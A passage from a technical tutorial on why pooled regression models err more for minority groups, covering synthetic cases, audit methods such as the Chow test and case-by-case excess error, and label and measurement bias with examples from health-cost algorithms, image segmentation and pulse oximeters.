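A line fitted to either group alone has an error of 0.006, so the curve is equally hard to approximate in both ranges, and almost all of B's error of 0.285 is excess error. The best slope is 1 over A's range and 3 over B's. When A makes up 90 per cent of the data, the fitted slope is about 1.62, and the line is too low for most of B.

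As in the earlier example, adding x² as an input removes both errors in Case 3. It can't do so in Case 1, where members of A and B with the same x have different expected outcomes, because no function of x alone can be right for both. When an analyst finds a gap, trying a more flexible model before adding group membership can therefore help show which case applies.

The repair looks easier here than it would be in practice because the data have no noise. In Case 3, even a curve fitted only to A's rows would predict B perfectly. With noisy outcomes, the curve's predictions would vary by chance with the training sample. Because the curve would have to extrapolate to reach B, the average variance of its predictions would be about 85 times as large over B's range as over A's. Some rows from B would then help, even though both groups follow the same law.

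### Case 4: the control

In Case 4, both groups have slope 2 and the same level, and A makes up 99 per cent of the training rows. Both groups have an error of 1.00. In a single run the two errors typically differ by less than 0.01, so a difference that small in Case 1 could be due to chance.

The result does not depend on the large sample. With 1,000 training rows, only 10 of them from B, the expected error is 1.002 in both groups, because they share the same true line and A's 990 rows help estimate it. A line fitted only to B's 10 rows would have an expected error of 1.26.

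Centring B's inputs on 3 instead of 0 makes the control stricter. The groups then barely overlap, much as in Case 3, but both errors remain 1.00 in a large sample because a straight line is the correct form.

### Evidence from a published generator

In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) built a program that generates synthetic data with chosen kinds of bias, and it provides a larger version of the control. Each simulated person has a salary and lives in one of four city zones. The person's score is the sum of the effects of salary and zone plus random noise. The outcome, such as whether the person repays a loan, is yes if the score exceeds a cut-off. Without any added bias, salary, zone and outcome are unrelated to group membership. The user then turns on one or more biases against a protected group.

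| Kind of bias | What the generator changes |
|---|---|
| Historical bias | It lowers the protected group's salaries or scores, or moves its members towards zones that reduce the score, before setting the outcome. |
| Measurement bias in an input | It replaces salary with a noisy substitute that is too low for the protected group. The true outcome still depends on real salary. |
| Measurement bias in the outcome | It adds noise to the score and lowers it for the protected group, then records an outcome based on the altered score. |
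| Representation bias | It keeps only those members of the protected group who have the lowest salaries. |
| Omitted variable | It removes salary from the inputs for everybody. |

The generator sets most of these biases by subtracting a constant, which a user can increase step by step. Historical bias in the score has the same structure as Case 2, where B's outcomes are lower by a fixed amount at every input. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) points out that historical bias and measurement bias in the outcome are mathematically equivalent in this generator. They differ only in whether the lower outcomes are real or a recording error, and a user who sees only the recorded data cannot tell which. The paper's own experiments replace the fixed subtraction with a chance of flipping a yes-or-no value.

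The generator can also delete members of the protected group at random, which changes only the group's share of the data. Baumann and colleagues write that "this single mechanism is not sufficient to create disparities", though it may worsen existing ones. The supporting experiment appears in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper with its supplement. Each data set started with 100,000 rows, half from each group. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on two thirds of the rows and tested it on the rest.

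With no bias and equal groups, the model was right 86 per cent of the time and identified 82 per cent of actual positives in both groups. The experiment then cut the protected group to between 1 per cent (roughly 500 people) and about 0.01 per cent (about five people) of the majority's size. This had no effect on accuracy or any of the fairness measures, except in what Baumann calls degenerate cases. Those exceptions are unsurprising, since one or two people in a test set are too few to measure a group's error rate.

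Deleting people by salary, so that only the lowest earners in the protected group remained, instead opened large gaps in how often the model predicted yes and in how many true positives it identified. Both procedures shrink the group, but deleting by salary also changes its makeup. A researcher who wants to study imbalance alone should therefore delete rows at random, and anyone who reports harm from "underrepresentation" should say how the missing people differ from those who remain.

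The null result doesn't show that imbalance is harmless in general, because it applies only to groups that follow the same law, as the generator's groups do unless the user adds a bias. The supplement discusses the problem in Case 1, which it calls aggregation bias, but suggests simulating it, along with other biases that arise in the model, by subtracting a constant from the protected group's predictions. This is a poor substitute for a pooled fit because it would give the group a nonzero mean residual, whereas its mean residual in Case 1 is zero, and because the size of the error would not depend on the group's share of the data.

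### A result that seems to contradict the control

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, conclude that imbalance in group size alone creates a gap between groups. They trained a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on 6,000 rows with 15 inputs. Half the outcomes in each group were positive. They reduced group B from 3,000 rows to 60 and enlarged group A to keep the total fixed. They tested on 5,000 rows for each combination of group and outcome. As group B shrank, the gap between the groups in the share of actual positives identified generally grew, while overall performance stayed comparatively stable.

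The disagreement with Baumann and colleagues is mostly about what "alone" means. Ma and colleagues keep each group's distribution fixed while they change the groups' shares, but the two distributions differ from the start. Each combination of group and outcome has its own distribution of inputs, so the same inputs can imply different chances of a positive outcome in A and B. Their theorem assumes such a difference just below the point where the classifier switches from no to yes, where a member of B must be more likely to be positive than a member of A with the same inputs.

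They derive the condition by asking how the best prediction at a given input changes as B's share grows. The same calculation works for least squares. Let w be B's share, let g_A(x) and g_B(x) be the densities of the inputs in each group, and let m_A(x) and m_B(x) be the average outcomes at input x. The best single prediction at x, for a model that can take any form but does not use group membership, changes with w at the rate

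g_A(x) g_B(x) (m_B(x) − m_A(x)) / ((1 − w) g_A(x) + w g_B(x))².

In Case 4 the difference m_B(x) − m_A(x) is zero everywhere, so the share has no effect. In Case 1 the densities are equal and the difference is −x, so the rate is −x, which matches the fitted slope's fall from 2 towards 1 as B's share grows. In Case 3 the rate is zero both because the groups follow the same law and because their ranges do not overlap, so one of the densities is always zero. The share still affects the straight line in Case 3 because the formula assumes a model that can take any form, and a straight line cannot follow the curve.

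Baumann and colleagues' Python package `biasondemand` can generate data close to Case 1 with yes-or-no outcomes. The option `l_y_b` lowers outcomes for high-salary members of the protected group, which weakens the relation between salary and outcome in that group. The option `p_u` deletes members of the group at random, and smaller values delete more of them. Using both options makes the groups differ in size as well as in how salary relates to outcome. The model's inputs should exclude group membership. The test rows should come from a separate run without `p_u`, so that they include enough members of the protected group to measure its error.

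## Measuring each group's error in a fitted model

With real data, an analyst has to estimate each group's slope and noise floor from the available rows. The analyst first sets aside enough minority rows to measure the minority's error, then checks how the model errs in each group and refits it with group terms to see how much of the error was avoidable. Finally, changing the number of minority rows in training helps show the cause of the error.

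Case 1 can serve as a test because its answer is known. Suppose an analyst fits a single line to 18,000 rows from group A, where the slope is 2, and 2,000 rows from group B, where the slope is 1. The results below are the averages the analyst would get over many such samples.

### Holding out enough minority cases

A model usually has a lower error on the rows used to fit it than on new ones, so the analyst measures each group's error on held-out rows. If the residuals are roughly normal with a mean near zero, the standard error of a group's error (how much it typically varies by chance) is about √(2/n) times the group's error, where n is the group's number of held-out rows. That is 14 per cent of the group's error at 100 rows and 5 per cent at 800.

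Occasional very large residuals make a group's mean squared error harder to estimate precisely. The estimate's relative standard error is √((κ − 1)/n), where n is the number of cases from the group and κ is the average fourth power of the residuals divided by the square of their average square. Normal residuals have a κ of 3. If κ is 9, the analyst needs four times as many cases as with normal residuals to get the same precision.

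In the trial run the analyst holds out 40 per cent of each group at random, which gives 7,200 cases from A and 800 from B. Taking the same fraction from both keeps A's share of the training rows at 90 per cent. Holding out extra rows from B would change the fit that the audit is meant to examine. If the minority is too small to hold out 40 per cent, the analyst can use cross-validation instead, fitting the model several times and leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that every row gets a prediction from a model that didn't use it.

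Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculate test-set sizes for a model that predicts pain on a scale from 0 to 100. They expect the model to explain 40 per cent of the variance in outcomes (an R² of 0.40). For the precision they chose, the test set needs 184 people to compare average predicted and observed pain, 235 to estimate the residual variance, 258 to estimate the slope of observed on predicted values, and 886 to estimate R². To measure the slope equally well in a 10 per cent minority, a random test set would need about 2,580 people, so that about 258 of them belonged to the minority.

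A sample large enough to meet the usual guidance can still include very few people from some groups. In an example about kidney injury, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* starts from a recommended minimum of 511 patients for developing a model. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

With so few cases, failing to find a gap is weak evidence that none exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a simulation in which a test detected the same planted gap in about 9 per cent of runs with 5 subgroup members and 95 per cent with 120. It recommends treating a subgroup without a significant gap as unresolved. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) adds that finding no gap may also mean that the audit examined the wrong features. Both papers study classifiers, but the problem is at least as serious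 for squared errors. With 100 cases from B and a very large sample from A, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect the gap four times in five only if B's error were about 50 per cent higher than A's. With 800 cases from B, the error would need to be about 15 per cent higher.

In simulations of subgroup gaps, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that standard 95 per cent confidence intervals were badly miscalibrated in very small groups and became more reliable from about 200 cases.

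### What each measurement catches

The table gives the results of the trial run, with one standard error after each ± sign.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | 7,200 | 800 |
| Group error | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 1.81 ± 0.09 |
| Mean residual | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.05 |
| Slope of residuals on predictions | +0.05 ± 0.01 | −0.47 ± 0.02 |
| Group error after refitting with group terms | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.05 |
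| Excess error, compared case by case | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |

A group's error includes noise as well as every kind of misfit. Chen and colleagues test a gap by dividing it by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. Here the gap of 0.80 is almost nine standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but the gap could still plausibly come from noisier outcomes in B.

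A group's mean residual shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average, as in Case 2, but it does not reveal the wrong slope here. To detect the wrong slope, the analyst regresses the residuals on the predictions within each group. A slope of −0.47 in B means that when the prediction rises by 1, the average outcome rises by only 0.53, so the model exaggerates the differences between B's members. Extra noise in B's outcomes would not produce such a slope.

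The regression of residuals has to use predictions, not observed outcomes. People with high outcomes tend to have had positive noise, so even a perfect model underpredicts them on average. With B's true line, regressing residuals on predictions gives a slope of 0, but regressing them on outcomes gives 0.5.

The mean residual and this slope can both miss errors in the coefficients. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pooled coefficients are 1 and 1 while B's own are 1.5 and 0.5. The mean residual is zero because the inputs have mean 0, and the slope is zero because the two coefficient errors cancel, yet B's excess error is 0.5. Regressing B's residuals on each input would reveal both errors.

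R² is a poor basis for comparing groups because it depends on how much outcomes vary within each group. In the trial run, predicting each group with its own true line would give an R² of 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B, even though both groups would have an error of 1.00.

### Separating excess error from noise

To find out how much of B's error the pooled fit causes, the analyst refits the model to the same training rows, adding group terms that give each group its own intercept and slopes. Both models then predict the same held-out cases. The refit is used here for measurement, whether or not anyone would use separate models in practice.

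For each case, the analyst subtracts the refit's squared residual from the pooled fit's, then averages the differences by group. Chen and colleagues point out that noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when two models are compared. Comparing case by case also makes the estimate more precise. In A, the standard error of the excess error is 0.002, whereas treating the two measured errors as independent would give 0.024, too large to detect an excess of 0.010.

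The method can fail when B has few rows and the model has many inputs, because the refit then estimates B's coefficients imprecisely. With 50 normally distributed inputs, 200 training rows from B and a noise variance of 1, B's refitted model would have an error of about 1.34. A pooled fit with a true excess error of 0.30 would have an error of 1.30, so it would look slightly better than the refit. Chen and colleagues had this problem in preliminary tests, where separate classifiers had higher error rates in both groups. One solution is to penalise large group terms, so that the model departs from the pooled coefficients only where B's rows provide enough evidence.

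The refit's error can also include more than noise. In Case 3, which has no noise, a line fitted to B alone still has an error of 0.006. If a more flexible model predicts B's held-out cases better than the refit does, part of the refit's error comes from the form of its model.

### The Chow test

Economists often use a test that Gregory Chow proposed in 1960 to check whether two groups have the same regression coefficients. The analyst fits one regression to everybody and one to each group, and adds up the squared residuals in each fit. Call the sums S, S_A and S_B, and let k be the number of coefficients, including the intercept. The test statistic is

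F = [(S − S_A − S_B) / k] ÷ [(S_A + S_B) / (n_A + n_B − 2k)].

The numerator of F is the reduction in squared error from fitting separate coefficients for each group, divided by the number of extra coefficients. The denominator estimates the noise variance. If the groups' true coefficients are equal, F is close to 1 on average. In the trial run, with 12,000 training rows and two coefficients, F is about 540, and any value above 3.0 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

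F grows with the number of rows, so even a small difference between the groups' coefficients can produce a large F. Suppose the slopes were 2 and 1.98 and there were a million rows, 90 per cent of them from A. F would be about 19, which is highly significant, yet pooling would raise B's error by only 0.0003. In a small sample, a large difference can fall short of significance. With 90 rows from A, 10 from B, and slopes of 2 and 1.5, F would typically be about 2, which is not significant, although pooling would raise B's error by 0.20. The test shows whether the data can distinguish the coefficients, but the analyst still needs the excess error to judge whether the difference matters.

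The test also assumes that both groups have the same noise variance. If the smaller group has noisier outcomes, the test finds differences too often, so it is safer to test the group terms jointly with standard errors that allow for unequal variances. The test can also reject equal coefficients when both groups follow the same law, as it would in Case 3, where the straight line that best fits the curve is different in each group's range.

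### Varying the number of minority rows

Refitting the model on different numbers of rows from each group helps to distinguish error caused by scarce data from error caused by a shared model that cannot suit both groups. The analyst draws random subsets of the training rows, fits the model to each, and averages the errors on the same held-out cases.

| Training rows from A | Training rows from B | Pooled error in A | Pooled error in B | Error in B with group terms |
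|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 120 | 1.01 | 1.81 | 1.02 |
| 10,800 | 1,200 | 1.01 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 10,800 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Training the pooled model on ten times as much data in the same proportions leaves group B's error at 1.81, so a shortage of data is not the cause. Keeping 120 rows from B and adding rows only from A raises B's error to 1.98. Using equal numbers of rows from the two groups lowers it to 1.25. When the model includes group terms, B's error depends only on the number of rows from B, and even 120 rows are nearly enough to minimize it.

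For a linear model, the analyst can also calculate how much predictions would vary between training samples. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to choose a training set's size and to compare precision across subgroups. Their example predicts children's lung capacity from age, height and sex. Older guidance suggests at least 237 children, but it takes 694 to keep every 95 per cent confidence interval no wider than 0.3 litres.

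A model can fit a group poorly even when its intervals are narrow, because the interval calculation assumes that the linear model is correct. In the trial run, the interval around the pooled prediction at x = 1 is about 1.9 ± 0.03, while group B's average outcome there is 1.

### The experiments behind this approach

Chen and colleagues separated error into noise, bias and variance to help choose a remedy. If the groups differ in bias, the remedy is a more flexible model; if they differ in variance, more rows; and if they differ in noise, additional inputs. They tried this on three data sets, fitting learning curves to the errors over 50 random splits.

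The first dataset contains 32,561 American census records, a third of them from women, and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model missed a different share of high earners among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40 per cent when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. The fitted curves suggest that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Yet the model's overall error was lower for women, the smaller group. By one estimate, the unavoidable error rate was 4 to 7 per cent for women and 10 to 19 per cent for men, so the difference in noise probably outweighed any disadvantage women had from being the smaller group.

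Group size also predicted error poorly in the second data set, which covers 25,879 intensive-care patients. White patients made up 71 per cent of the total, but Hispanic patients, who made up about 3 per cent, had the lowest error in predicted mortality. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups. Data from more cancer patients seemed unlikely to help, and Chen and colleagues recommended collecting further inputs, such as laboratory results.

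The third example is the closest to least squares with a dominant group. The task is to predict the rating in a book review from its text, and 18 per cent of the 13,244 reviews concern books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.224 for men's books and 0.358 for women's. Chen and colleagues then fitted a linear regression with 1,939 reviews of men's books, and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number to all 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. Extra minority rows can therefore remove a gap, but their number and their share rose together, so, as with the smile detector, it is unclear which was responsible.

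Chen and colleagues' learning curves for the random forest also suggest errors of about 0.001 for both sexes with unlimited data. That would mean a review's text determines its rating almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. They warn that the limit of such a curve is difficult to estimate, and illustrate the problem with a synthetic regression. The measured part of a learning curve is much better evidence than its extrapolation.

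Later researchers have used the same split elsewhere. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020), for example, applies it to models trained partly on rows without recorded outcomes.

### Bounds based on outcomes and predictions

Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, object that collecting more data is often expensive or impossible. They look for the source of unequal errors in the distributions of outcomes and predictions instead. Their first result is

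error in A + error in B ≥ ½ (W_outcomes − W_predictions)²,

whenever W_outcomes is the larger of the two distances. Each W is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one group's values would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In Case 2, B's outcomes are 3 lower than A's while the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The two errors must therefore add up to at least 4.5. With shares of 90 and 10 per cent they add up to 9.38.

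The second result limits the gap:

|error in A − error in B| ≤ 8M²d + 3Mc.

Here M is a limit on the size of all outcomes and predictions, and d measures how much the groups' outcome distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantity c is the average difference between the groups' mean predictions for people with the same outcome. The bound is often too loose to be informative. No squared error can exceed 4M², so the bound rules out no possible gap once d reaches 0.5.

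Chi and colleagues conclude that minimising overall error inevitably produces a gap if the outcome distributions differ. An upper limit above zero cannot prove that. The stricter version of Case 4 is a counterexample, because both groups have an error of 1.00 even though B's inputs and outcomes are much higher than A's. Neither result includes the group share, so neither can predict which group will have the larger error.

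Chi and colleagues also trained neural networks to represent people in a way that keeps a second network, which is given the outcome, from predicting their group. They tested two versions on five data sets. The version based on Wasserstein distance was more reliable, while the other sometimes failed to reduce the gap on three of them. As the penalty for revealing group membership increased, both the gap and R² generally fell. A gap can shrink because the better-served group's error rises, so an audit should report both groups' errors as well as the gap.

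### When nobody recorded the groups

An analyst may not know which group each person belongs to, because of privacy law or missing records. The analyst can still search for clusters of similar people with unusually high errors, but this search can produce false positives. If the analyst runs independent tests on 20 clusters at the 5 per cent level and none has a real problem, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent.

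Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, show how to guard against this. Their tool repeatedly splits the data into clusters that differ in a chosen measure, which could be the squared residual. In simulations with no real differences, the clusters still differed substantially on the rows used to find them, but not on new rows. They therefore find clusters on one part of the data and test them on another, using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, and with 20 tests an analyst needs nearly twice as many cases as with one test to have the same chance of finding a given gap.

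Holstege and colleagues applied the tool to an algorithm that Dutch authorities used to select students for checks on housing grants. It divided 214,599 students into three clusters, in which 3, 19 and 50 per cent were classed as high risk. Based on national statistics, an estimated 10, 17 and 41 per cent of the students in these clusters had a non-European migration background, so the tool had detected a known disparity without using data on origin. They compared risk classifications rather than errors because true outcomes existed for only 3,179 students. The smallest cluster size they considered was 5,000, so the tool could not have isolated a minority smaller than that.

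In *Mining the Minoria*, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) try to find small groups by looking for combinations of inputs along which most people lie close together and a few form a long tail. They then check whether the model does worse in the tail. A person has to judge whether the people in the tail form a meaningful social group. In data on 400 college applicants, accuracy was 61 per cent in the most extreme tenth, compared with 70 per cent overall, and that tenth had 2 women per man, compared with 1.1 overall. But a tenth is only 40 applicants, and the standard error of their accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance.

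Dehghankar and Asudeh note that their method requires groups that a straight boundary can nearly separate. The trial run doesn't meet this requirement because the inputs have the same distribution in A and B, so no search of the inputs can find B if nobody recorded membership. A search for high errors would instead lead to extreme values of x. At x = 2 the average squared error is 1.36, but nine in ten people there belong to group A, whose error at that point is only 1.04.

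## Telling unequal fit apart from biased labels and biased measurements

The trial run's answers were trustworthy because the synthetic data contained no recording errors, but real records often contain them. *Label bias* means that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the true outcome in one group. *Measurement bias* means that an input has a different offset, scale or amount of noise in one group. Either bias can produce the same residuals as a pooled fit that fits a minority group poorly, but the remedies differ, and the usual remedies for unequal fit make the effects of label bias worse.

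### When one group's recorded outcomes are too low

Suppose the true outcome in both group A and group B is 2x plus noise with variance 1, and x has mean 0 and variance 1 in each group. Group B's recorded outcomes are all 1 too low. If 90 per cent of the rows come from A and 10 per cent from B, the pooled line has the correct slope but lies 0.1 too low. The mean residuals, calculated from the recorded outcomes, are +0.1 in A and −0.9 in B.

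The residuals would be exactly the same if B's outcomes really were 1 lower, as in a milder version of Case 2. An analyst cannot tell from the recorded data whether B's outcomes are really lower or were only recorded as lower, as with the two equivalent biases in Baumann and colleagues' generator.

The line underpredicts the true outcome by 0.1 for everyone in both groups. The table compares this fit with the two obvious attempts to help B.

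| Model | Recorded error in A | Recorded error in B | True error in A | True error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit, 90% from A | 1.01 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Pooled fit, equal shares | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Separate intercept for each group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Balancing the data closes the recorded gap but moves the line to 0.5 below the truth, so the model now underpredicts both groups by 0.5. A separate intercept looks best because it brings both recorded errors down to the noise floor, but it puts B's line 1 below the truth, and half of B's true error of 2.00 is then excess error.

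If B's labels are off by d and A has a share p of the rows, the pooled fit's excess error, measured against the true outcomes, is (1 − p)²d² in both groups. Giving B a separate intercept raises its excess error to d². A's weight in the pooled fit therefore reduces B's error when only B's labels differ, although it increases B's error when B's outcomes really differ.

Label bias can also look like a difference in slopes. Suppose B's true outcomes rise by 2 for each unit of x, but its recorded outcomes rise by only 1, as might happen if supervisors rated everyone in B close to the middle of the scale. The recorded data then match the running example. The pooled slope of 1.9 is nearly right for both groups, and each has an error of 1.01 against true outcomes. Fitting a separate slope to B's recorded outcomes would raise B's error against true outcomes to 2.00.

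This protection works only if the model cannot tell the groups apart. If the inputs reveal who belongs to B, or are distorted in the same way as the outcomes, the model can learn the recording error.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the next year from the past year's insurance claims, which include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital in the study used this prediction as a score of health need. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to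 consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. An audit of the residuals would have found that, if anything, the score slightly underpredicted costs for Black patients.

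The score was a poor predictor of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more kidney failure at the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care even when they have insurance, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill a Black patient is.

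The recorded costs were accurate. They became biased labels only when hospitals used them as a measure of need, so checking the records for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

Black patients made up 12 per cent of the sample, and the model had no input for race, yet they did not get the protection that B gets in the synthetic case. This is probably because the inputs include the previous year's costs and treatments, which unequal access reduces much as it reduces the next year's costs. A group term would have changed little, because costs were already similar for Black and White patients with the same score.

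To measure the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, each to predict a different outcome, and examined the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

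| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group almost doubles between the first row and the last. Overall accuracy gives little reason to worry about the choice of outcome, because each model is reasonably good at finding patients who score high on the other outcomes.

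The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the outcome, from cost to an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

The count of chronic conditions is the better outcome, but it may also be somewhat biased because it depends on diagnoses in medical records. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so some of their conditions may have gone undiagnosed. If so, the remaining gap is larger than it appears.

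### Audits that rely on flawed labels

In the hospital case, the health records contained a second outcome to check against. Two studies of image segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object such as a tumour, measured how wrong an audit can be when no such check is available. The neural networks in these studies do not minimise squared error, but the studies compare flawed labels with trusted ones in the same way.

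In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast scans with two outlines of each tumour, one from expert radiologists and one from an automated program. They trained a model on the expert outlines, with 349 patients in each of three age groups, and scored the overlap between its outlines and the reference outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

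- Against the expert outlines, the model averaged 0.730 for patients of 40 or younger and 0.770 for those of 55 or older, a gap of 0.040.
- Against the automated outlines, the same model had a gap of 0.056.
- A second model, trained on the automated outlines, had a gap of 0.066 against the expert ones.

The flawed labels exaggerated the first model's gap by 40 per cent, and training on them appears to have widened the real gap. The age groups were equal in size, so the original gap can't have come from one group outweighing the other. A gap of 0.036 remained when each age group had the same mix of easy and hard cases, and Parikh and colleagues conclude that tumours in younger patients are intrinsically harder to outline. The changes between gaps are less certain than the gaps themselves. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.016. Comparing the same patients makes the changes more precise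 than that figure suggests, but the researchers tested only the gaps for significance.

Flawed labels can also hide a widening gap. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 face photographs and shrank the outlines for a chosen proportion of the women, but not for the men. They measured overlap as the percentage of the area covered by either of two outlines that both share. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the gap in overlap between men and women was 11.4 points on the flawed labels and 5.5 on the correct ones. With three quarters shrunk, the gap fell to 10.0 on the flawed labels but roughly tripled, to 17.0, on the correct ones.

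The synthetic case suggests why. A face usually reveals a person's sex, so the network can fit the data as if it had a group term. Once most of the women's labeled outlines are too small, it can learn to draw women's outlines too small as well, matching the flawed labels instead of the true outlines.

Parikh and colleagues also tried to detect such errors without any correct labels. Their method trains a model on some of the images, applies it to the others, and counts the pixels where the model's confident prediction differs from the label. For women, the rate of such mismatches rose from 3.1 per cent with no altered outlines to 9.3 per cent with a quarter altered and 15.0 per cent with half. For men, it stayed near 3 per cent. The method works because the model can learn from the unaltered outlines what a correct outline looks like. When all of the women's outlines were too small, the method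 gave a weaker signal.

The method also cannot distinguish bad labels from hard images. In photographs of skin lesions with no artificial errors, the disagreement rate was 13.9 per cent for lighter skin and 27.2 per cent for darker skin. Worse outlines for darker skin could explain the difference, but so could lower contrast between the lesion and the skin around it.

The same limit applies in regression. If only some of B's outcomes are recorded too low, and by much more than the noise, B's residuals form two clusters and the error is visible. If every outcome in B is off by the same amount, the residuals form only one cluster and nothing in the recorded data shows the mistake.

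An analyst can find out whether the labels are biased by independently checking the outcomes of a small sample of people. For each person, the analyst subtracts the recorded outcome from the checked one, which cancels the ordinary noise in outcomes. If B's recording errors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, 25 checked cases from B give an estimate of the mean with a standard error of 0.2. The analyst needs to choose the cases at random and check some from A as well, since A's labels may also be wrong.

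### An input that reads too high in one group

Now suppose all outcomes are correct, but the instrument that measures x reads 1 too high for every member of B. Both groups still follow the same true relation, with slope 2 and noise variance 1.

The offset increases the variance of the recorded inputs but not of the outcomes, which flattens the pooled line. When A makes up 90 per cent of the data and B 10 per cent, the recorded inputs have variance 1.09 and their covariance with the outcome is still 2, so the slope is 2/1.09, or about 1.83. The intercept is −0.18. The mean residuals are about +0.18 in A and −1.65 in B, and the group errors are 1.06 and 3.75.

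This gap is real, unlike the gap under label bias. B's predictions are too high by 1.65 on average, and checking the outcomes would confirm it. Balancing the groups' shares of the training data changes the mean residuals to +0.8 and −0.8 and gives both groups an error of 1.80, which is lower than before for B and higher for A.

Giving B a separate intercept works much better. B's line becomes 2x − 2, which exactly cancels what the faulty reading adds, and both errors fall to 1.00. If the instrument instead doubled B's readings, the group term would need to give B its own slope, which would again correct the predictions.

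The instrument is still wrong. If someone replaces it with an accurate one and keeps the model, the predictions for B will be 2 too low and B's error will rise to 5.00. A group term also doesn't correct the reading for people who act on it directly, such as a nurse who follows a fixed cut-off.

### Extra noise in one group's input

Random noise in B's input is harder to deal with. Suppose B's readings are correct on average but have added noise of variance 1, while A's are exact. The best slope for predicting B's outcomes from its noisy readings is 1 instead of 2, because half of the variance in the readings is noise. The two groups' best slopes are the same as in the running example, but even B's own best line has an error of 3.00.

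With group shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the pooled slope is 1.82 and B's error is 4.34. Adding group terms lowers that error by 1.34, to 3.00, and giving the groups equal shares lowers it to 3.22. Neither extra rows nor group terms can bring B's error below 3.00, because the data don't include each person's true x.

Better measurement can lower the best achievable error for B. Averaging two independent readings for each member of B halves the noise variance and lowers this error to 2.33, and averaging four lowers it to 1.80. Repeated readings also provide an estimate of the noise variance, which is half the variance of the difference between two readings of the same person.

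Finding an offset requires comparing the instrument with a trusted one. Repeating the measurement would not reveal it, because an instrument that reads 1 too high will do so every time.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. Researchers can check its readings against arterial blood samples, so the errors in this input are unusually well known.

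In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five pulse oximeter models that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. They collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements from 903 intensive-care patients, recruiting extra patients with darker skin. They measured skin tone with an optical instrument because race and ethnicity are poor substitutes for it.

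On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. A difference this small matters because the scheme told patients to seek medical help at readings of 94 per cent or below, and many true values lie close to that point. When true saturation was 92 per cent or lower, between 7.6 and 62.2 per cent of readings for darker skin were above 94 per cent, depending on the model. For lighter skin, the range was 1.2 to 26.9 per cent.

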